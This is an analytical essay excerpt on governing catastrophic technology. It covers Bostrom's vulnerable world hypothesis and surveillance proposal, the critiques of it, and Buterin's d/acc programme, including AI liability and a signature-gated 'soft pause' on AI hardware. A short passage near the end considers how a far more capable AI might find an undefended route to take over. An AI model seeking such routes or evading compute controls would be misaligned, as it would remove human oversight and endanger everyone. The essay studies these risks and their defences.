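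The disagreement exposes a gap in the two-player model. If large AI companies count as part of society, their growth makes society look stronger even while most citizens become weaker. Hammond's company towns would then look like the product of a society too strong for its state, even though their residents would live under something closer to despotism.

### Two kinds of too little control

Hammond said on the podcast of Harris's organisation that the idea of the narrow path comes from Acemoglu. Aza Raskin, one of the hosts, said that Harris's TED talk had borrowed a little from a talk by Hammond. Harris uses the idea differently. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, too little control means a state too weak to stop feuds, as in Montenegro. The chaos Harris describes includes dangerous new biology, which one group could release even in a country with good courts and a capable tax authority.

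Private power displacing the state is a different problem from a single group causing a catastrophe. Hammond distinguishes misuse from what he calls "valid use of unprecedented scale", such as millions of people filing lawsuits they have every right to file. Each lawsuit is harmless, but together they stop the courts from working. By contrast, a handful of people can cause a catastrophe while everyone else behaves well.

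The attacks of 2001, which Hammond discusses in the first *AI and Leviathan* essay, show that a few people can do great harm without shifting the balance between state and society. Nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, and letters containing anthrax killed five. Yet the United States was not an Absent Leviathan, and its society had not grown too strong for it, because nineteen people barely change how well a whole society can organise. Similarly, if 100 million people receive a model that could help them make a weapon, and one in ten million would use it that way, ten people become dangerous but the balance hardly moves.

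The two problems affect each other. A state too weak to inspect laboratories or investigate crimes will be bad at preventing catastrophes, and, as Suleyman warns, a catastrophe can upset the balance between state and society. The security measures that the United States introduced after 2001 outlasted the fear that produced them, and Hammond thinks the country overreacted. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is useful here because a well-organised society is better able to take back emergency powers. But the theory gives no estimate of how likely an attack is or how much control would prevent one.

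A government that wants to restrict open-weight models because someone might use them to make a pathogen therefore needs evidence that the models add to the danger and that the restriction would reduce it. It can't justify the restriction by citing the corridor, but the corridor helps to estimate the harm the restriction could do, because the extra power that licences give to governments and approved companies is more dangerous where courts and the press are already weak. Hammond values open models as a check on monopoly, but warns that releasing dangerous ones too quickly could bring about the surveillance state that supporters of open models fear.

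Bullock and colleagues do not clearly separate the two problems when they discuss AI that helps large numbers of people coordinate. They suggest that public safety may require limiting access to it, and compare such limits to the rules for dangerous biotechnology. Rules on pathogens affect a few laboratories and don't reduce citizens' ability to organise, but limits on coordination tools would, and citizens need that ability to restrain the state. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, such limits could therefore push a country out of the corridor.

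Conversely, a better-balanced state can't be relied on to prevent catastrophe. Faster courts and competent tax auditors would help a government that is losing its functions to private companies, but they would do little to stop someone making a pathogen. Trial and error, which Hammond and his co-authors recommend for reforming institutions, is also unsuited to preventing catastrophe. A government can try an AI arbitrator in one city and withdraw it if it fails, but it can't test a policy on pathogens by waiting to see whether a pandemic follows.

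## Bostrom's vulnerable world and the case for preventive policing

Governments can learn by trial and error only if they survive their mistakes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, considers what would follow if some invention made survival very unlikely.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, because nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

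Bostrom's main example is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

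In this history, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the US government closes physics departments, the expelled students speculate about the danger, and some guess correctly. Scientists abroad discover the secret independently. After a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

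In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) makes the example less fanciful with a calculation. At wholesale prices, electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion costs only about 50,000 dollars. Bombs are therefore expensive because they need one scarce kind of material, not because of the energy they release. Szilard could not have known in 1933 that they would need it.

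### The exact hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition is his description of the present world order, and it has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States can't reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
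2. Limited global governance. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is 1.2 billion people. That share is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less.

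Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks occasional region-wide destruction would be enough to persuade many people who distrust surveillance to accept such measures. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply doom, because a vulnerability can close again if protection becomes affordable, and the world can survive an open one by changing any of the three features.

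### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation. Easy nukes are one example, but a technology that is harder to use also qualifies if it is destructive enough. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

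A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors, usually states, both the means to devastate civilisation and a reason to use them. The Cold War became more stable in the 1960s, when each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack, largely thanks to its submarines. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first would have come through relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither side wanted.

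In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because they have an incentive to, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. The flood of individually legitimate lawsuits that Hammond fears has the same structure, on a much smaller scale.

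In Type-0, devastation is an accident. Even well-coordinated people would go ahead, because they would wrongly believe that the benefits exceed the risks. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts ordinary matter, and then the Earth, into strange matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their calculations may contain a mistake. Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

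### Why restraint and better motives are not enough

Four changes could stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, very effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two have limited promise.

Stopping technology altogether would require an end to inventive activity almost everywhere, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He favors more selective restraint. He would discourage laser isotope separation, a cheaper way to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones so that the protection arrives first or soon after. This gains time but can't solve the problem if destruction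 keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

Narrower measures fail in particular cases. Secrecy doesn't stop others from making the same discovery. Controls on materials work for plutonium but would not work for a material as common as glass. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

Bostrom's case against relying on better motives is less obvious. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might remove only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk. He gives no formula, but a simple reconstruction produces his figures. Let *R* be the number of people who would use the technology to destroy, and *K* the number of attacks needed for devastation. Nobody knows *K* in advance. An attacker might be able to kill a million people or a billion, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Devastation follows if *R* is at least as large as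 *K*, and the share of the risk that disappears when *R* is halved is

log 2 / log *R*

He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide, and by the formula, halving a residual of *R* = 8,000 removes 7.7 per cent of the risk. The figure is 10 per cent for a residual of 1,000 and 5 per cent for a residual of a million. The reduction for 8,000 is small because halving changes the outcome only if *K* lies between 4,000 and 8,000. If each attacker can kill ten million people, 120 attackers are enough to cause 1.2 billion deaths, so the world is no safer with 4,000 of them than with 8,000. Even a 90 per cent reduction, to 800 people, would remove only about a quarter of the risk.

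Bostrom assumes the one-in-a-million figure and offers no data for it. His argument also depends on nearly everyone being able to use the technology. If only 20,000 specialists could use it, the expected number of undeterrable people among them would be 0.02, and screening that removed half of such people would cut the danger roughly in half. Bostrom accepts this point, and thinks closer screening of laboratory staff could make a real difference in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, before it becomes easy to use.

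### The High-tech Panopticon

That leaves policing and governance. If 8,000 people could each destroy a city and no threat would deter them, the police would have to stop almost all of them beforehand. Bostrom illustrates what this might require with the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or send a drone or police unit. People may remove the tag only in places with adequate sensors of their own. Automatic blurring protects some privacy, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how such a system could be used.

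Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around 140 US dollars per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about 1.08 trillion dollars. At market exchange rates, world GDP that year was roughly 88 trillion dollars, so the cost would be about 1.2 per cent and the claim narrowly fails. It holds in purchasing-power terms, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, because GDP was then roughly 135 trillion dollars and the cost would be 0.8 per cent. Growth and inflation since 2019 have brought the market-rate figure down to about 1 per cent.

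The system would be harder to afford in poor countries than the global average suggests. In a country with a GDP of 1,000 dollars per person, it would cost 14 per cent of national income, yet Bostrom thinks that against some pathogens it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without safeguards. The 140 dollars per person is a condition in his argument, not an estimate of the system's cost. One officer at 14,000 dollars a year would use the whole budget for 100 people, so software would have to do nearly all the watching, with few false alarms.

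Policing would also do little to prevent war between great powers. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might even make a nuclear first strike more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively. Preventing such wars requires global governance, which could ban the destructive use of a weapon and inspect every country for violations. Some Type-1 dangers require both policing and global governance. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger other countries far more than a failed state that harbours terrorists does now.

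Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for clear evidence of a threat before building a surveillance system. The superpowers lived with an acknowledged risk of nuclear annihilation for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take many years to build, while the time between a dangerous publication and its first use might be hours or days. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

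### What Bostrom does and does not advocate

Many readers have taken the paper as a plea for mass surveillance. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported Bostrom's April 2019 TED talk under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Bostrom told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it observes that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective policing, supported by mass surveillance, and good ways of resolving the worst global coordination problems.

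Bostrom's claim is conditional. He writes that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the opposing arguments, warns readers not to infer that they are weak, and gives no overall verdict. He suggests starting with partial measures in biotechnology, such as running background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone else.

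The misreading is understandable, though. In the policy implications listed at the start of the paper, Bostrom writes without much qualification that a general capacity to guard against easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". For the purposes of his hypothesis, he would also accept a single superpower strong enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency, even by illegitimate means, which would be an extreme concentration of power.

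Bostrom briefly discusses the totalitarian risk. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system. In a note, he considers rulers who kill much of their own population. Today this would usually provoke revolt and ruin the economy, but an AI police force could suppress the revolt and robots could replace the workers. He adds that these rulers would probably also have much less motive to kill, because the police force would already keep them secure.

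Bostrom calls a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one is a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and showing each official only the information a decision requires. He leaves open how likely these safeguards are to work. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny if a government would otherwise rush through a cruder one after an attack. He thinks even an overall increase in that risk might be worth accepting.

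Whether preventive policing is worth accepting depends on how the risk of permanent tyranny compares with the devastation it could prevent. In a 2023 UnHerd interview, *How AI will lead to tyranny*, Bostrom explained that an existential risk need not mean extinction, because humanity could also become permanently locked into a bad state. A world government that could detect every conspiracy against it might cause this. The comparison is harder because his threshold for devastation includes events from which people could recover. Suppose that permanent tyranny would be ten times as bad as a recoverable devastation. A system that lowered the chance of devastation by 10 percentage points would be worth having only if it raised the chance of permanent tyranny by less than 1 point. Nobody has reliable estimates of either change in probability.

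### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. He thinks that anyone who looks for new advantages of stronger governance should look just as hard for new disadvantages. He also notes that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage, with guns, germs or computer hacking, but says he has never seen a data series that shows this. He later added two comments in support. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found that it rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were only about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and heavy weapons need large support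 teams.

This is good evidence against a steady trend, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on one. A black ball could arrive suddenly, and nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of explosive power that ended in 1944. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire, since carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to make a hot enough spark might set the deserts alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations for this planet, and the example doesn't show how likely such a discovery is on Earth, but it does show how a world could be vulnerable without any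 warning in its history.

The same feature makes the hypothesis almost impossible to test. It concerns all future technologies, and even one devastating invention would not prove that devastation had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen contrasts it with a Friendly World Hypothesis, the view that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even under the present world order. He believed this for most of his life, and thinks that many enthusiasts for technology still assume it without argument. That seems fair, but people who want to build a Panopticon also need evidence, and stronger evidence than people who want background checks in laboratories.

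Hanson worries more generally that "bad cases make bad law". It is very hard to weigh an extreme and unlikely scenario that favours more government against an equally extreme and unlikely one that favours less. Neither Bostrom nor Hanson has a method for this, and Hanson recommends improving the quality of governance first.

### Could the danger be reduced at its source?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković finds it odd that Bostrom treats invention as random and then tries to control its consequences. He proposes mapping possible technologies and their dependencies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that researchers could see dangerous branches in advance and avoid them. He compares this to the knowledge of a car mechanic, who doesn't know every part in detail but understands how they fit together well enough to find a fault.

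A mechanic, however, works on a machine that someone has already built and others have repaired many times. A map of black balls would also guide anyone who wanted to find one. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself create dangerous information, and Nielsen gives an example. The weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb, but withheld the details. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design himself. Ćirković's map might still be useful for broad areas of research, where it could show which protective work to fund first.

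Second, Ćirković thinks Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual too much as a fixed group. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it, as happens to Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien invasion of Earth. If he is right, mass surveillance could create some of the people it is supposed to catch, and their attacks would then justify more surveillance.

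The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for how often it happens. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens Ćirković's argument. If halving a residual of 8,000 removes about 8 per cent of the risk, doubling it adds only about 8 per cent, which effective policing could easily outweigh. The effect would be more serious among the staff who run the system. They are few and have unusual access, so a small increase in the number of bitter or fanatical people among them would matter a great deal.

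David Manheim's *The fragile world hypothesis* (2020) argues that complexity can itself be a source of catastrophic risk. If a series of ordinary failures could bring down a closely connected economy, the police would have no plotter to intercept, and a single worldwide monitoring system would be one more thing everybody depended on.

### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen calls Bostrom's solution extreme and suspects there are others, but he thinks it deserves more than reflexive dismissal. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He is encouraged by how little effort has gone into this. Most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or competition, and have served the regime before the public. He is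 surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens.

That comparison supports him less than it seems to. Apple can't arrest anyone, and its customers have courts and a press that would punish serious abuse. A system that must stop an attack within hours needs the power to arrest, and it has to keep working if the courts and the press decline. Nielsen's guarantees would have to hold against the government that runs the system, and no technical design can ensure that alone.

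### Enlightenment values and antidotes

Tabarrok (2022), who defends political liberty and rapid technological progress, makes the most thorough attack on Bostrom's remedy. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that even someone who cares only about existential risk should reject a global surveillance state. States have caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. By Tabarrok's figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world government would have to stay in power to carry out its task, so it would hunt dissenters as well as terrorists.

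Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's claim when he writes that even a small credence in the hypothesis would require watching everyone. Bostrom calls for that only if one person could kill billions with a pathogen. But Tabarrok's argument about states still holds, because it concerns what governments do with such powers once they have them. Bostrom would reply that a world state might also prevent wars, which caused some of the deaths on Tabarrok's list. That reply doesn't address massacres inside a state's own borders, and victims of a world government would have no neighbouring country to flee to.

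Tabarrok proposes speeding up progress instead. He thinks nearly every dangerous technology has at least one antidote. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, could counter an engineered virus. If antidotes exist, drawing many balls at once makes a danger less likely to arrive without one, and drawing them faster shortens the time people are exposed. He expects governments to be bad at identifying the dangerous technologies. A ban on laser enrichment would stop General Electric and Hitachi, which want it for power stations, but would have much less effect on North Korea.

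Drawing many balls at once helps, but the gain may be small. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and its antidote. The black ball comes out before the antidote half the time if balls are drawn one at a time, and in an earlier batch about 45 per cent of the time if they are drawn ten at a time. Even this gain assumes that people are safe when both are invented together. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, in one place, while a vaccine protects people only after factories have made billions of doses and health workers have given them. Faster invention doesn't shorten that delay unless manufacturing and distribution speed up too.

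## Buterin's d/acc: making defence easier without central control

Vitalik Buterin wants defences that are ready before an attack, such as clean indoor air and computers that are hard to break into. He also wants people to be able to use them without depending on a government or a large company. He calls this programme d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

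Buterin (2023) introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism*, a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted more enthusiasm for technology and trusted markets to build it. Buterin agrees with him in part, pointing out that life expectancy rose so much over the last century that the world wars look like brief interruptions. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the right one. For example, the air became cleaner after London's Great Smog of 1952 because people worked to clean it.

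Bostrom had already recommended developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Buterin credits the idea to the effective altruism movement and adds a political claim of his own.

### Why easy defence might protect freedom

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that decentralised, democratic and liberal institutions do best where defence is easy. Where defence is hard, he expects a "war of all against all" that eventually ends in "rule by the strongest".

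If several towns can easily raid one another and have no good way to keep raiders out, each has a reason to strike first, because it could lose everything by waiting. Eventually the frightened ones accept a protector with an army. He taxes them to pay for it, and then nobody is strong enough to make him leave. If a wall and a few dozen volunteers could stop the raiders, the towns would not need him.

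Buterin's main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions, and many people don't know who the president is. He credits good political strategy and the mountains. His contrasting example is the Eurasian steppe, open grassland with few natural barriers.

Switzerland fits the claim only partly. Mountains helped the cantons defeat the Habsburgs at Morgarten, but the cantons already had their own assemblies. Montenegro was at least as mountainous, but its clans pursued blood feuds instead of using courts as the Swiss did. The Alps also did not stop a French army from occupying Switzerland in 1798 and imposing a centralised republic that lasted five years.

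The steppe fits better. Rival tribes raided one another until Genghis Khan united them in 1206 and led them on the conquests that Tabarrok counts among the deadliest in history. But for most of its history nobody ruled the whole steppe, although the ground was just as open. In Buterin's third example, the stateless societies of the South-East Asian highlands that James C. Scott described, people went to the mountains partly to escape the states in the valleys, so they may have wanted freedom before the mountains protected them. These few cases make it plausible that easy defence helps free institutions survive, but easy defence doesn't seem to be enough to create them.

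Castles are a harder case, which Buterin raises when he says he doesn't want the kind of defence medieval lords had. A castle protected its owner from invaders and also from the peasants he taxed. Good air defences and secure phones protect a modern dictator in the same way. So easy defence favours freedom only if ordinary people can have it too.

Buterin also prefers defence because of his experience with Gitcoin Grants, a programme that funds public projects around Ethereum with a formula that rewards the number of donors more than the size of their donations. After some Twitter influencers became top earners in one round, he proposed letting people pay a dollar to reduce a project's share, which many participants hated. He concluded that groups without a central authority are bad at punishing harm, as mob justice illustrates. Defence reduces their need to punish. If vaccines arrive quickly,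 for example, there is less reason to pursue people for spreading a disease.

### Four fields of defence

Buterin divides physical defence by scale, into protecting large structures and protecting against biological threats. He divides digital defence by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. He uses "cyber defence" for cases where they would agree, such as a thief emptying someone's online wallet, and "info defence" for protection against lies, since reasonable people often disagree about who is spreading them.

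**Large-scale physical defence.** Buterin thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so he values equipment that works without them. One example is Starlink, which has helped keep Ukraine online during the war. Its dishes connect to satellites, so they still work when bombs cut the local cables. But one company, SpaceX, runs the network and can refuse service. Solar panels with batteries, which Buterin also recommends, fit his programme better because each household can control its own.

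**Biological defence.** Filters remove infectious particles from indoor air, so each sick person infects fewer others. Buterin imagines an epidemic in 2042 that fades within two months because buildings filter their air and 60 per cent of people wear masks when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay home when they test positive.

Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect four others. If filters halve this to two, then for the epidemic to shrink, the 60 per cent of people who follow the advice must prevent about 83 per cent of the infections they would still cause. If filters remove 70 per cent of transmission, leaving 1.2, the same people need to prevent only about 28 per cent. Most of the protection in the story therefore has to come from the filters. Filters also work against an airborne virus that nobody has identified, and they need little cooperation once somebody installs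 and maintains them, but they do nothing about diseases that spread through water or insects.

**Cyber defence.** A zero-knowledge proof lets people prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A modern passport contains data that the issuing government has signed digitally. Software on the holder's phone can prove to a website that the signature is genuine without disclosing a name or passport number. It can also generate the same code each time that passport is used on that website, so the website can reject a second registration. A forum could then keep out thousands of fake accounts without knowing who its members are. It would still have to trust governments not to issue passports to people who don't exist.

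Buterin's examples of **info defence** include prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens. A price of 60 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 60 per cent. Someone with good reason to believe the chance is 80 per cent can expect to gain 20 cents per contract by buying, and this buying raises the price. No central authority has to decide in advance which forecast is right. Buterin admits that most markets have too few traders, and a wealthy trader who wanted to mislead people could distort a small one. He also praises Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. He concedes that "defence" is partly a forced label for such tools, since some of them mainly help well-meaning people to agree.

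### What each part of the name does

Buterin explains why he wants technology to be decentralised, defensive and fast by removing each requirement in turn.

Without defence, d/acc becomes a decentralised form of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Spreading power widely may prevent a particular group from becoming dictators, but if attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or that someone will offer protection and then stay in charge. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who started e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, debated Buterin in 2026. Buterin shares the movement's impatience with slow drug approvals but not its enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks relies on the assumption that the strongest country will always be on the right side.

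Without decentralisation, defence can lead to something like Bostrom's freedom tags. Buterin objects that the central authority may itself cause the danger. He notes that research funded by major governments may have started the Covid pandemic, though its origin is still disputed. He also blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

Without acceleration, people would try to defend themselves by slowing progress. Buterin thinks this would sacrifice too much, because technology has done so much good. He also considers it unstable unless a totalitarian government enforces it, since whoever cheats gets ahead. He grants, however, that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far.

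### If there is little time

Researchers worried about AI safety told Buterin that his programme might suit a world with fifty years to prepare, but that human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he replied that he gives some weight to timelines of five, fifty and five hundred years, and that anyone who gains extra time needs to know how to use it. By January 2025 he considered the objection about short timelines the most compelling criticism he had received, and he added two proposals for slowing dangerous AI.

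Buterin was wary of ordinary regulation. California's proposed SB-1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon reported training a strong model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their armed forces, which he regards as the most likely source of an AI disaster.

#### Liability

His first proposal is to make people pay for the damage AI causes, starting with users, because they decide what a system does. This would push developers towards tools that follow a user's intentions and away from systems that act on their own. It would also give companies less reason to monitor every customer or lock out whole countries.

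However, an anonymous user with no money can't pay for a catastrophe, so Buterin would also extend liability to the companies that deploy AI as a service, and perhaps to the developers who build it. An open-weight model may have no deployer, but he expects the most powerful models to remain closed.

His most original idea is to extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks. Suppose an attacker takes over a university's neglected servers and uses them to shut down a power grid. The university would owe part of the damages, so it and every other owner would have a reason to secure their equipment beforehand, and no agency would need to approve anybody's software. The rule could also ruin a small clinic that did its best to secure its equipment, and Buterin warns against putting liability everywhere.

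Liability is weakest against the largest harms. Suppose a company worth 100 billion dollars takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most 100 million, because it can lose only what it has. It therefore bears 1 per cent of the risk it creates. Buterin grants that militaries and other actors above the law would also escape liability.

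#### The soft pause

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running each week only if the chip received digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

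The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the three bodies couldn't switch off one customer's machines and leave another's running. Consumer laptops wouldn't have the chip, and Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them. Inspectors could check data centres at random.

ZN.UA's *The Shield Must Be Cheaper Than the Sword*, a Ukrainian commentary from 2026, calls this "probably the most centralized instrument imaginable" and asks who would hold it. The signatories would have much less power than the operators of a surveillance system, since they couldn't read anyone's data or choose what the machines compute. But they could shut down all the machines at once, including any that hospitals and banks relied on. Because all three must sign, any one of them could demand concessions by threatening to refuse.

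Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental shutdowns likely. Suppose each body independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any week, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a budget dispute. The chance that all 156 signatures needed in a year arrive is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21 per cent. If any two signatures were enough, the chance of a year without a shutdown would be about 98 per cent, but two bodies could then keep the machines running when the third had good reason to stop them.

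The design leaves no easy way to exempt armies, which is partly why Buterin likes it and the main reason governments might refuse it. A country that makes its own hardware could leave out the trusted chip and keep computing while its rivals stopped. Buterin himself makes this argument against slowing technology down. Random inspections could prevent such evasion only if governments let the inspectors in. He still prefers an equal limit on everyone to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive lead and then essentially force limits on China.

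Buterin describes both proposals as temporary. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so a pause helps only if people use it to build defences. He claims that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency, but gives no evidence for the ratio.

### Mandated diffusion

In 2023 Buterin asked people online whether they would rather have one organisation monopolise advanced AI for a decade or have it delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The polls were small, and their respondents are unlikely to represent the public. The results led him to wonder whether governments could ban the most advanced AI research and require developers to open-source the rest.

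In *Balance of Power*, an essay from December 2025, Buterin argued for mandated diffusion, or rules that force technology to spread beyond the organisations that first control it. His experience with Ethereum explains why he doesn't leave this to the market. Prysm, the most popular program for running the network, once had a share above 70 per cent. Its share fell below 45 per cent because the community worked to reduce it.

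Mandated diffusion would limit concentration, but it could increase proliferation, for example if a law required OpenAI to publish GPT-6 Cyber. The policy fits the rest of d/acc only if defenders gain more from a release than attackers do. It also requires a government with considerable central power, enough to make the largest companies share.

### Defences that arrive too late or help attackers

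Most of Buterin's historical examples are problems that people solved after living with them for years. London, for example, survived its smog long enough to clean the air. These examples are weak evidence that people would solve a problem that could destroy civilisation the first time it occurred.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* warns that a small lead in intelligence could produce a very large lead in offensive power. Buterin described a similar problem to 80,000 Hours. If every AI system grows exponentially at the same rate, a 10 per cent lead stays at 10 per cent. If the growth rate rises with capability, the leader pulls away. Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow. As an example of the second, two systems might start at 1 and 1.1 and each improve at a rate equal to the square of its capability. They would reach 5 and about 9.2 after 0.8 units of time, and 10 and 110 after 0.9 units.

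Buterin replies that an AI system would need some way to take over, and that defences can block the obvious ones. Secure computers make hacking harder, clean air makes a plague less dangerous, and better information tools make people harder to manipulate. These defences would help against a system only somewhat more capable than its opponents, but a far more capable one might find a route nobody had thought to defend. For the long term, he suggests merging human minds with AI through brain-computer interfaces, which are still a long way from making that possible.

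Few technologies are purely defensive, either. The ZN.UA commentary points out that the same recognition software steers a Ukrainian interceptor towards an incoming drone and a strike drone towards a column of vehicles. It concludes that the law should govern how people use a technology, but later recommends a law that sorts technologies by whether they favour attack or defence, which would bring back the problem of classifying those that do both. *Trust Everything* gives the example of a cryptographic protocol that protects its users but could also let attackers coordinate undetected.

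Buterin replies that "freedom" and "equality" also have unclear boundaries, and people still use them as principles. This reply works better for deciding what to fund than what to ban. A foundation that wrongly classifies an air monitor as defensive wastes some money, while a government that bans encryption because it wrongly classifies it as offensive deprives everyone of its protection. The reply also works better for biology than for warfare or software, since a ventilation system is hard to use as a weapon, but a program that finds security flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

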